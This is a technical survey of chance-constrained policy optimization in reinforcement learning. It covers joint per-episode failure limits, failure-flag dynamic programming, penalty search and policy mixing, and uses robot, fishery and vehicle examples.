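# Chance-constrained policy optimization with an explicit per-episode failure probability

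## What it means to limit the probability of failure in an episode

Chance-constrained policy optimization is a branch of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A designer sets the largest acceptable probability of failure in one run of a task, such as 1 in 1,000, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward without exceeding it. Typical uses are robots, power networks and chemical plants, where random disturbances make it very expensive or impossible to prevent every failure. Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning instead limit the average safety cost, and behaviour that meets one limit can far exceed the other.

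### A robot, a room and a drop

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with an open stairwell in the floor. The standard model for such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, the tiles the robot can stand on), a set of actions (the directions it can drive), the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action (the wheels sometimes slip, so the robot sometimes lands on a neighbouring tile), and a reward for each step (a small deduction for time, a large bonus at the far door). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

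A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run of the task from its start to its last step $T$, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The unsafe set $U$ is the row of tiles along the edge of the stairwell. The shortest way to the door runs right beside these tiles, so the reward favours a path close to them.

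An episode contains a failure if the robot enters $U$ at any step. Write $p(\pi)$ for the probability of that event under policy $\pi$, and $\delta$ for the failure limit, the largest value of $p$ that the designer allows. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(\pi)=\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\in\{0,\dots,T\}\big)\le\delta .$$

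The requirement $p(\pi)\le\delta$ is a joint chance constraint because a single probability covers all the steps. Some papers state it as a minimum probability of staying safe. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) requires the whole trajectory to stay in a safe set with probability at least $\alpha$, which is $1-\delta$ in the notation here. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) calls a policy that meets the requirement $(1-\delta)$-safe.

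The failure probability accounts for everything random in an episode: the starting tile, the policy's choices and the slips of the wheels. A robot that just meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 and crosses the room 10,000 times a year will fail about ten times a year. The limit applies to the average over starting tiles. If one start in a hundred puts the robot on a tile from which it fails one time in ten, that tile accounts for the full 1 in 1,000, and the robot must never fail from any other tile. The constraint applies to the finished policy and does not limit failures during training.

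Failure can also mean that a total accumulated over the episode grows too large. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give each step a safety cost and require the (discounted) total to stay at or below a threshold $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They intend this for events such as overloads in energy systems, which can occur without any single step looking alarming.

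### Limits per step and limits on average

A stage-wise chance constraint requires $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(s_t\in U)\le\delta_t$ for every $t$, which limits the probability of being unsafe at each step separately. Policies with the same probability of being unsafe at each step can have very different probabilities of failure per episode. Suppose the robot has exactly a 0.1% chance of standing in the edge row at each of 100 steps. If the unsafe steps all fall in the same few episodes, the failure probability of an episode is 0.1%. If each falls in a different episode, it is 10%. Schmid and colleagues attribute the popularity of stage-wise constraints to tasks that never end, where the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions, so a joint constraint would be impossible to meet. For tasks that do end, they argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful.

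An expected-cost budget limits the average total safety cost of an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B .$$

If the cost $c$ is 1 on every unsafe step and 0 elsewhere, the left-hand side is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A Markov decision process with such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process.

Suppose the robot could follow either of two policies. Policy A enters the edge row in 10% of episodes and leaves after one step. Policy B enters it in only 1% of episodes but stays for ten steps. To calculate the stage-wise measure as well, we assume that episodes last 100 steps, that A's step in the edge row is equally likely to be any of them, and that B's ten steps there fill one of the episode's ten consecutive ten-step blocks, chosen at random.

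| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps in an episode with a failure | 1 | 10 |
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of being unsafe at any given step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Failure probability of an episode | 10% | 1% |

Both policies satisfy a budget of 0.1 unsafe steps and a stage-wise limit of 0.1%. Only the joint constraint distinguishes them, because their per-episode failure probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The right measure depends on the harm. If harm builds up over time, as it does with a dose of radiation, it is sensible to limit the average, and A and B are about equally good. If a single visit to the edge could destroy the robot, A is much worse than B.

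Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can stay within a budget even if every trajectory contains a violation, provided the violations are small enough. For example, with a budget of one unsafe step per episode, a robot that clips the edge row once on each crossing is within budget but has a failure probability of 100%.

An episode with a failure has at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at least $p$ (this is the union bound). Setting the budget equal to $\delta$ therefore guarantees $p\le\delta$, but it can be stricter than necessary. At a failure limit of 1%, the budget allows an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps, which rules out policy B even though B meets the limit.

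### A probability is also an average

It would be wrong to conclude that a budget is an average and a failure probability is something of another kind. Give each trajectory a mark of 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not. The average mark is the failure probability:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\}\big].$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write both constraints as $\mathbb{E}[g(s,a)]\le 0$, where $g$ may be any bounded function of the full sequence of states and actions. For a budget, $g$ is the sum of the per-step costs minus the budget. For the joint constraint, $g$ is $1-\delta$ minus an indicator that equals 1 when every state was safe. They note that a budget constraint with a suitable step cost can imply the joint constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The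 two formulations differ in whether $g$ can be split into a sum of per-step terms.

An expected-cost constraint limits the probability of failure directly when each episode ends at its first failure. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; the paper dates from 2005) treats error states as terminal and adds one extra state that the process enters after the episode ends. Moving from an error state to this extra state costs 1, and every other move costs 0. An episode's total cost is therefore 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of an error. If the robot's crossing stops at the first contact with the edge row, an expected-cost budget of $\delta$ is equivalent to the joint constraint. If the robot can come back from the edge and carry on, the state also needs a flag that records whether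 the episode has already failed, so that the cost is charged only once.

The equality also requires costs to be undiscounted. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward or cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so later events count less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a fall, so a constraint on the discounted sum allows policies that fail late. Geibel and Wysotzki set $\gamma$ to 1 for the risk, whatever its value for the reward.

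### Putting a price on failure

Most methods for constrained problems turn the constraint into a price. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward, the algorithm maximizes

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(p(\pi)-\delta\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where the number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the robot has three routes and the failure limit is 1%. Since $\lambda\delta$ is the same for every route, it is enough to compare $J-\lambda p$.

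| Route | Reward | Failure probability | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 500 | Score at λ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the edge | 100 | 4% | 96 | 80 | 20 |
| Through the middle | 94 | 1% | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| Along the far wall | 80 | 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At $\lambda=100$, each percentage point of failure probability subtracts one point from the reward. This penalty is too small, so the route beside the edge scores highest even though it breaks the limit. At $\lambda=2{,}000$, the robot stays along the wall, which is safer than the designer asked for and earns 14 points less reward than the route through the middle. With any $\lambda$ between 200 and 1,400, the robot takes the middle route, which earns the most reward of the routes within the limit.

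Nobody knows the right value of $\lambda$ beforehand, so algorithms search for it, raising $\lambda$ when the current policy fails too often and lowering it when the policy fails less often than the limit allows. Schmid and colleagues, who treat $\lambda$ as a reward for staying safe, use bisection to search for the smallest value whose best policy is safe enough. Chen and colleagues interpret the value of $\lambda$ at the optimum as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy. They also warn that using a fixed $\lambda$ does not in general solve the constrained problem.

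That warning applies to a designer who writes a penalty for failure into the reward, because such a penalty fixes $\lambda$. Deducting 100 points at the robot's first step into the edge row corresponds to the $\lambda=100$ column of the table, where the robot still fails in 4% of episodes. Geibel and Wysotzki object to such penalties because the designer does not know how large a risk will result. They also find it inappropriate to let a chemical plant's yield offset the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake. Their algorithm weights the reward instead of the risk, and increases that weight until the risk passes the designer's threshold.

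### Where the constraint came from

Limits of this kind are older than reinforcement learning. In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper proposed a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they described a form of programming that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits" and studied when such a problem becomes an ordinary one without randomness. Nemirovski and Shapiro, in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006), also credit Prékopa and Symonds, a co-author of Charnes and Cooper. The joint form, which restricts the joint probability of several random conditions, began with Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

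Constrained Markov decision processes developed separately. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) studied the Lagrangian approach to limits on total expected cost and a related linear program. The standard reference is the book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* by Altman (2021), first published in 1999. Its typical problem has a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, for which the average is usually what matters.

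Geibel and Wysotzki treated the probability of reaching an error state as the second criterion of a constrained Markov decision process. They tested the idea on a tank that feeds a distillation column. The outflow should stay close to a set value, while the tank level and the concentrations must stay within given intervals with a chosen probability. Other researchers had already solved this problem by chance-constrained programming, assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm needed only simulated episodes and did not rely on those assumptions, but it was a heuristic with no general guarantee of convergence on continuous problems like the tank.

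### What learning papers limit instead

Twenty years on, the joint constraint is still a minority choice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven formulations and list representative work for each. A count of their 46 entries gives this picture:

| Formulation | What it limits | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | Average total safety cost per episode | 22 |
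| State constraint | Average discounted number of visits to unsafe states | 4 |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of an unsafe state at any step | 4 |
| Expected cost per step | Average cost at each step, each with its own threshold | 4 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | Total cost, with probability 1 | 2 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed threshold | Cost at every step, with probability 1 | 8 |
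| Almost-sure cost per step, varying threshold | As above, with a threshold that changes over time | 2 |

Of the 46 entries in the survey, 26 limit an average total over the episode, though the proportions are only indicative because the entries are the survey's own selection. The almost-sure formulations allow no violations at all, which usually reduces reward.

Convenience explains much of this. Safety cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. A joint constraint does not allow this substitution. Wachi and colleagues call the joint problem quite challenging to solve directly and observe that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Of the works they list, one assumes known linear dynamics, and another replaces the joint constraint with a conservative budget on unsafe steps. Chen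 and colleagues suspect that a missing formula is part of the reason. Well-known constrained algorithms need the gradient of the constraint, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, and no formula for the gradient of the failure probability was readily available before their work.

Existing software reinforces the habit of using cumulative-cost formulations. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues advise that it is easiest to use a common library such as OmniSafe or FSRL, and these libraries mostly implement the two cumulative-cost formulations. They include none of the survey's four joint-constraint formulations, only one of which has public code from its authors. The survey is two years old, and practice may be changing. Mestres and colleagues train a humanoid robot and a small drone with a method that allows joint constraints, and Lu and Yi work directly with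 the probability that total cost exceeds its limit.

### Why the joint constraint is harder

Suppose the robot touches the edge row at step 20. The episode now counts as a failure whatever the robot does next, so the constraint no longer matters and the best actions for the remaining steps are those that earn the most reward. A robot on the same tile at the same step that has not touched the edge row still has reason to be careful. The best action therefore depends on the past as well as the present tile. Dynamic programming in its usual form, an exact method that works backwards from the last step and assigns one value to each state, cannot account for this. Schmid and colleagues identify this dependence across time as the only obstacle specific to joint constraints. The others they name, difficult probability integrals and a nonconvex feasible set, affect stage-wise constraints equally.

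The feasible set is the collection of policies that meet the limit, and it is convex if blending any two of its members always gives another member. Suppose a single steering parameter decides how the robot passes the stairwell. At $-1$ it passes safely on the left, at $+1$ it passes safely on the right, and at 0, halfway between, it drives straight in, so the feasible set is not convex. An algorithm that improves a policy by small steps can then get stuck on one side even if the other is much better. An expected-cost budget can also give a nonconvex set in terms of the steering parameter. But as Lu and Yi explain, it is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often, on average, a policy visits each combination of state and action. A problem with a known model then becomes a linear program, which computers solve routinely. The failure probability has no such linear form in general,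 because average visit counts do not show whether ten unsafe steps fell in one episode or in ten, which is the only difference between policies A and B.

Nemirovski and Shapiro recall results by Prékopa and others that guarantee a convex feasible set for certain well-behaved distributions. But an efficient method also has to compute the probability, and they call the combination of convexity and an efficiently computable probability a "rare commodity". In one of their examples, the coefficients are uniformly distributed over a box. The feasible set is convex, but no efficient algorithm can compute the probability accurately unless P = NP.

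Often the only way to check a chance constraint is to simulate episodes and count failures, and Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that this takes too much computation when the allowed probability is small. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, a policy exactly at the limit gets through 1,000 test episodes without a failure 37% of the time, and a policy that fails twice as often does so 14% of the time. Optimizing from samples takes even more simulation. One approach they discuss draws random outcomes in advance and requires the solution to satisfy the constraint on every one. For a convex problem with 200 decision variables and a limit of 1%, the standard formula requires 285,063 outcomes to be 99% sure of a valid solution. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, it requires about 3.8 million.

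## Computing the best policy exactly when the model is known

When the designer knows the probability of every next state, a computer can calculate a policy's failure probability without simulating any episodes. Adding a binary variable to the state to record whether the episode has already failed removes the dependence on the past. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the best policy for a given failure penalty $\lambda$, and a simple search finds the right $\lambda$.

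### Where ordinary dynamic programming goes wrong

Since $-\lambda p=\lambda(1-p)-\lambda$, a penalty of $\lambda$ for each failed episode is equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus of $\lambda$ for each episode without a failure. Dynamic programming works backwards, picking for each tile the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next tile.

The bonus causes a problem at the last step, where the backward calculation begins. A robot that ends on a given tile earns the bonus only if it stayed safe throughout, so the tile has two possible values, but the table can hold only one. Averaging the two doesn't solve this, because the share of robots that arrive safely depends on earlier actions, which the calculation has not chosen yet.

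### The failure flag

Schmid and colleagues solve this by storing the missing information in the state. Write $f_t$ for the failure flag:

$$f_0=\mathbf{1}\{s_0\in U\},\qquad f_{t+1}=\max\big(f_t,\ \mathbf{1}\{s_{t+1}\in U\}\big).$$

The flag $f_t$ is 0 until the robot reaches an unsafe tile, and 1 from then until the end of the episode. (Schmid and colleagues store the opposite value, $b_t=1-f_t$.) At the last step the flag is 1 if and only if the episode contains a failure, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f_T]=p(\pi)$. The next tile and flag depend only on the current tile, flag and action, so the enlarged problem is again a Markov decision process.

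The bonus now depends only on the final value of the flag, and the backward calculation goes through:

$$W_T(s,f)=\max_a r(s,a)+\lambda(1-f),$$

$$W_t(s,f)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s',f')\Big],\qquad f'=\max\big(f,\mathbf{1}\{s'\in U\}\big).$$

Suppose the robot has one move left. A short move earns 10 points but slips into the edge row 2% of the time, and a long move earns 4 points and never slips. With flag 0 and $\lambda=500$, the short move has an expected value of $10+0.98\times500=500$ and the long move has a value of $4+500=504$, so the robot takes the long one. With flag 1, the robot can no longer earn the bonus, so it takes the short move for its 10 points. The table therefore stores a separate move for each flag value, even at the same tile and step.

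The flag adds little computation. It at most doubles the number of states, and an unsafe tile never occurs with flag 0. When the flag is 1, the best actions maximize reward alone and don't depend on $\lambda$, so the algorithm computes them once and reuses them for every value of $\lambda$.

### Searching for the price

Two checks come before the search. The first maximizes reward and ignores safety. If the resulting policy already meets the limit, the problem is solved with $\lambda=0$. The second ignores reward and computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each tile:

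$$V_T(s)=\mathbf{1}\{s\notin U\},\qquad V_t(s)=\mathbf{1}\{s\notin U\}\,\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

If even this safest policy fails with probability above $\delta$, no policy can meet the limit.

Otherwise the right price lies somewhere in between. Schmid and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ can never make the best policy fail more often or earn more reward. This makes bisection possible: the algorithm keeps a low price at which the policy fails too often and a high price at which it meets the limit, tests the midpoint, and replaces one end of the interval. The search can start from 0 and

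$$\lambda_{\text{init}}=\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\text{safest}}}{\delta-p_{\min}},$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the highest achievable reward, and $J_{\text{safest}}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the reward and failure probability of the safest policy.

The three routes from before run beside the edge (reward 100, failure probability 4%), through the middle (94 and 1%) and along the far wall (80 and 0%). The failure limit is now 2%. The starting value is $20/0.02=1{,}000$, and the first four steps go as follows.

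| Price tested | Best route | Failure probability | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Through the middle | 1% | 0 to 500 |
| 250 | Through the middle | 1% | 0 to 250 |
| 125 | Beside the edge | 4% | 125 to 250 |
| 187.5 | Beside the edge | 4% | 187.5 to 250 |

The interval narrows toward 200, the penalty at which the two routes tie. No penalty produces a route that fails exactly 2% of the time, because no such route exists. The middle route meets the limit but uses only half of the allowed failure probability.

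### Mixing two policies

To use the rest of the allowance, the algorithm chooses at random between the two policies at the ends of the interval. It does this once, before the episode starts, and keeps the chosen policy until the end. If $\pi_-$ is the policy at the lower price and $\pi_+$ the safer one at the higher price, the probability of choosing $\pi_+$ is

$$w=\frac{p(\pi_-)-\delta}{p(\pi_-)-p(\pi_+)} .$$

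For the two routes, $w=(4-2)/(4-1)=2/3$. The robot drives through the middle in two thirds of its crossings and beside the edge in the rest. It fails in 2% of all crossings and earns 96 on average, 2 points more than the best single route within the limit.

Choosing at random between two deterministic policies is always enough to get the best reward within the failure limit. Each deterministic policy is a point on a plane, with its failure probability on one axis and its reward on the other. Choosing among policies at random can achieve any weighted average of these points, and the averages form a convex shape. The best point within the limit is on the boundary of this shape, and every boundary point of a two-dimensional convex shape lies on a line segment between two of the original points. Schmid and colleagues show that no policy can do better than the best of these mixtures, even if it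 remembers the whole past and randomizes at every step.

The same picture shows why a penalty on the failure probability is enough to solve the constrained problem. For any $\lambda\ge0$, the maximum of $J(\pi)-\lambda(p(\pi)-\delta)$ is at least the best reward within the limit. Strong duality means that the two are equal at the right $\lambda$. In the example, both routes score 92 at $\lambda=200$, and adding back $\lambda\delta=4$ gives 96, the mixture's reward. If the designer requires a single deterministic route, the best reward is 94 and a gap of 2 remains.

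The search converges quickly. After $M$ steps, the mixture earns at most $\tfrac14\cdot2^{-M}\lambda_{\text{init}}$ less than the optimum. With $\lambda_{\text{init}}=1{,}000$, fifteen steps bring this bound below 0.01. In one of Schmid and colleagues' navigation problems, twenty steps were enough to guarantee a result within one millionth of the optimum.

A designer may still dislike the result because the 2% is an average over the random choice of route. One crossing in three carries a 4% risk, and the operator could know which crossings these are before the robot moves.

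### The joint constraint as a budget

With the flag in the state, the joint constraint becomes a limit on expected total cost. The cost is 1 when the flag changes from 0 to 1, and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is therefore $f_T$, whose expectation is $p$, so limiting the expected total to $\delta$ is equivalent to requiring $p\le\delta$.

This budget counts each failed episode once, however many unsafe steps it contains. For policies A and B from the earlier comparison, the usual count of every unsafe step gives 0.1 each. Counting only the first unsafe step in each episode gives 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B, because B's ten unsafe steps count as one.

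Geibel and Wysotzki used the same construction, with an extra state after an error, for episodes that end at the first failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) also uses it, adding special unsafe states and turning the chance constraint into a limit of $\delta$ on expected cumulative cost.

The flag also makes linear programming available, because visit counts can now separate flagged from unflagged visits. The failure probability is simply the probability that the last step is a flagged one. Let $x_t(s,f,a)$ be the probability of being on tile $s$ with flag $f$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. The joint constraint is then

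$$\sum_{s,a}x_T(s,1,a)\le\delta,$$

which is linear in $x$. This helps when the model is small enough to list its states.

Tasks without a last step have no final flag to read, so Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, add a second variable that equals 1 only at the first violation. Its expected sum over all time is the probability that a violation ever occurs. They also store the current discount factor $\gamma^t$, because later rewards count for less while a later failure counts in full, so the best compromise between them changes over time.

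Such a constraint can be feasible even if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the expected squared distance from a target halves at each step, starting from one thousandth of the squared distance at which the system could leave the safe set. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being outside the set is at most 0.001 at the start, 0.0005 one step later, and so on. Adding these bounds shows that the probability of ever leaving the set is at most 0.002, however long the task runs.

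Cordiano and colleagues report that their algorithm converges to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and feasible. This cannot hold for every problem, since no single route in the example earns 96. But their method is for systems with continuous states and actions, and Schmid and colleagues note that one deterministic policy is enough when the boundary of the convex shape has no straight segments.

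### When failure means exceeding a total cost

If failure means that the total safety cost exceeds a threshold $d$, one bit is too little memory. A robot that has used 9 units of a 10-unit allowance should be more careful than one that has used 2. Lu and Yi therefore store the remaining budget $b$, which starts at $d$ and falls by the cost of each step. The episode fails when $b$ drops below zero. For a policy that chooses its action from the state, the remaining budget and the time, the probability of failure satisfies

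$$q_t(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c_t(s,a)\big),\qquad a=\pi_t(s,b).$$

After the last charge, $q$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With discounting, the charge $c_t$ is $\gamma^t$ times the cost at step $t$. The failure flag is the special case in which an unsafe tile costs 1 and the threshold is 0, so the first unsafe tile makes the budget negative. As before, every episode that ends with $b\ge0$ receives the bonus $\lambda$.

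A table can hold only a finite number of budgets, so Lu and Yi cautiously round the initial budget down and each cost up. For tasks without a last step, they also set aside a small allowance for costs after the table ends. A policy that passes the rounded test therefore meets the original constraint, but the test can reject good policies whose total cost often ends just below $d$. For example, suppose the threshold is 2 and the table uses units of 0.3. The initial budget becomes 6 units, and a cost of 0.5 becomes 2 units. Three such costs are acceptable, but a fourth makes the rounded budget negative, even though the true total of 2 is within the threshold. Finer units reduce this problem but increase the number of states.

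Lu and Yi use the recursion mainly to certify policies for a model estimated from samples. They assume that some solver can find the best certified deterministic policy, but do not claim that it runs in polynomial time. The simple search over penalties on failure does not suffice for deterministic policies because it can miss the best one. At a limit of 0.5%, for example, no penalty would lead to choosing a route with reward 84 and failure probability 0.5%, because mixing the middle and wall routes does better.

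### Randomizing at every step

The mixtures above involve one random choice per episode. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that make a random choice at every step. It proves that, under continuity assumptions, some optimal policy flips a biased coin in each state to choose between two actions, where the actions and the bias can depend on the state.

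Their constraint requires that from every safe state the robot stays safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The limit therefore starts afresh at each step, unlike the joint constraint used so far in this chapter. In a given state, each action has an expected reward and a probability of staying safe. The best random choice maximizes the average reward while keeping the average probability of staying safe at least $1-\delta$. As with the routes, there are only two averages, so the policy needs to randomize between at most two actions. If $\delta=0$, every action chosen with positive probability must be perfectly safe, so the policy can always take the perfectly safe action with the highest expected reward and doesn't need the coin.

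Shen and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme with a single limit averaged over starting states. They train policies at several limits and use a linear program to choose the mixing probabilities, at most two of which need to be above zero. Mixing earns strictly more reward than the best deterministic policy where the best deterministic reward is a strictly convex function of the limit, because a straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it.

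In a numerical example, a point had to move past several dangerous regions to a goal. With the violation probability limited to 17%, the deterministic policy always took a detour, because a direct path between the regions would have exceeded the limit. Its mean reward was 0.87 in a thousand simulations. The randomizing policy sometimes took the direct path, compensated with a more cautious detour the rest of the time, and earned a mean reward of 1.83. The advantage ended at a limit of about 22%, where a deterministic policy could take the direct path too.

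The linear program averages the failure probabilities of two complete policies, which is correct if the robot chooses one at random at the start and keeps it. The implementation in the paper, as printed, draws a new random number at every step, so the robot can switch policies partway through. If one policy passes a stairwell safely on the left and the other safely on the right, switching between them could take the robot into the stairwell.

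### What an optimal policy does with its allowance

The optimal policy uses the permitted failure probability wherever it gains the most reward. Often this means accepting accidents on a fast route, but if failing carries little penalty, the policy may fail on purpose.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across the room, and the designer counts a missed delivery as a failure. The reward is the battery charge saved, since the constraint already limits missed deliveries. A crossing uses 20 units of charge and fails by accident 0.2% of the time, while standing still uses none. With a failure limit of 1%, the robot can save energy by deliberately failing about 0.8% of episodes, standing still in each, without violating the constraint.

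After a failure, the optimal policy stops avoiding unsafe states. In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle that had entered a forbidden area kept driving through it, because the penalty for failure already applied and leaving would have added to the cost being minimized. They also studied a fishery that had to keep at least 13 units of fish for 100 time steps with probability 75%. The stock had almost no chance of recovering below that level. The optimal policy fished aggressively early, and when a collapse became likely it tried to catch whatever remained.

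Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "controversial" for many applications. They think the formulation suits tasks that return to the same starting state and repeat indefinitely, and in which a constraint no longer matters once it is violated. The second condition holds for a robot that has fallen down a stairwell, but not for a fishery, where people still care how many fish are left after a violation.

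### Counting only the cost of safe episodes

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, propose removing the reward for deliberate failure by minimizing only the cost of trajectories that stay safe. They argue that the energy use of a crashed aircraft is irrelevant.

They illustrate the problem with a task of one step and two actions. The first action costs nothing and always fails. The second costs 1 and fails half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%, so the failure limit is 75%. If the policy takes the second action with probability $x$, it is safe with probability $x/2$ and has an average cost of $x$. The lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement has $x=0.5$. It takes the first action, which always fails, in half of all episodes, although always taking the second would double the probability of safety to 50%.

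The new formulation gives each trajectory $h$ a weight $a(h)$ between 0 and 1 and optimizes the weights along with the policy:

$$\min_{\pi,a}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[a(h)\,\text{cost}(h)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[a(h)\,\mathbf{1}\{h\text{ safe}\}\big]\ge1-\delta .$$

A failed trajectory contributes nothing to the constraint, so its best weight is 0. Its cost then disappears from the objective, and failing on purpose no longer reduces the objective. In the one-step task, always taking the second action is now optimal. The safe half of the episodes gets a weight of ½, which satisfies the constraint at $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ and gives a weighted cost of 0.25.

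But it does not increase the weighted cost either, because the old policy, with a weight of 1 on its safe episodes, also has a weighted cost of 0.25. Schmid, Miller and colleagues propose a second optimization to select the safest of several optimal policies. It maximizes the weighted probability of safety, which is 0.25 for both policies here, so it does not break this tie. They found no noticeable ambiguity of this kind in problems with more steps.

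The best weights are also 0 for safe trajectories whose cost exceeds $\lambda$. (The paper's derivation gives this cut-off as $\lambda\delta$, but its stated constraint and the program it solves both imply $\lambda$.) The zero weight is deliberate. If every safe trajectory had to count, a robot blown far off course by a gust could improve the objective by crashing, which would remove its high cost from the average. With a weight of 0, the robot can continue safely without its cost counting towards the average.

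The weight depends on the total cost, so the state must include the cost so far and whether the trajectory is still safe. One extra decision after the last step determines whether the trajectory counts. The result is again a constrained Markov decision process, so backward recursion and a search over $\lambda$ can solve it.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues compared the two formulations on a simulated vehicle that had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles. The cost was its total speed, and both hitting an obstacle and missing the target counted as failure. They searched for policies with a 60% probability of success in four environments and simulated each policy 1,000 times. These are the average costs:

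| Environment | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | All runs, standard | All runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
| Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

The standard policy's failed runs cost less than 1 on average because the vehicle mostly stayed near the start and never tried to reach the target. In the slit environment, changing the required probability of success changed only how many runs stayed near the start, not the cost of successful runs. The new policy used its allowed failure probability to take shortcuts close to obstacles, which reduced the cost of successful runs by 5% to 24% in three environments and by less than 1% in the simple one.

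The average cost over all runs rose in every environment, by between 1% and 27%. This is unavoidable because the standard formulation minimizes that average. A delivery company that pays for the energy of every run would do better with the standard policy. Many of the standard policy's failures were vehicles that stayed put, whereas the new policy's failures came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles. If a collision is worse than a missed delivery, the designer should give collisions a separate, stricter limit.

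The experiment allowed failure in 40% of runs, so the policy could fail deliberately in many of them. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would make deliberate failure so rare that it would usually have little effect on average cost. It would matter more if a single failure were a disaster.

The numbers are also approximate, because the computation divided position and accumulated cost into a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 cells. It took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of $\lambda$. Schmid, Miller and colleagues prove a bound on how much safety a policy computed on the grid can lose when applied to the continuous system. The bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, so a designer can compensate by requiring slightly more safety on the grid. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to small systems. The researchers also trained a neural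 network on the same task, which took at least an hour and a half per environment. Its successful runs had a higher accumulated cost than those of the grid policy in three of the four environments.

### High risk late in an episode

The failure limit applies to the probability calculated at the start of an episode, so the risk at a later moment can exceed it. Suppose that in one crossing out of 100 the robot slips into a corner next to the stairwell. A quick way out of the corner fails 60% of the time and a slow way 1% of the time, and the rest of the crossing is safe. With the quick way, the failure probability of an episode is $0.01\times0.6=0.6\%$. This is within a limit of 1%, so the optimal policy takes the quick way if it earns any more reward, even though the risk of failure is 60% once the robot is in the corner.

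*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) analyses the same difficulty when the robot can only partially observe the system's state. Its counterexample shows that a constraint set only at the start violates optimal substructure, the property that an optimal plan consists of optimal plans for its parts. If the robot solved the problem again in the corner with a fresh limit of 1%, it would abandon its original plan and choose the slow way.

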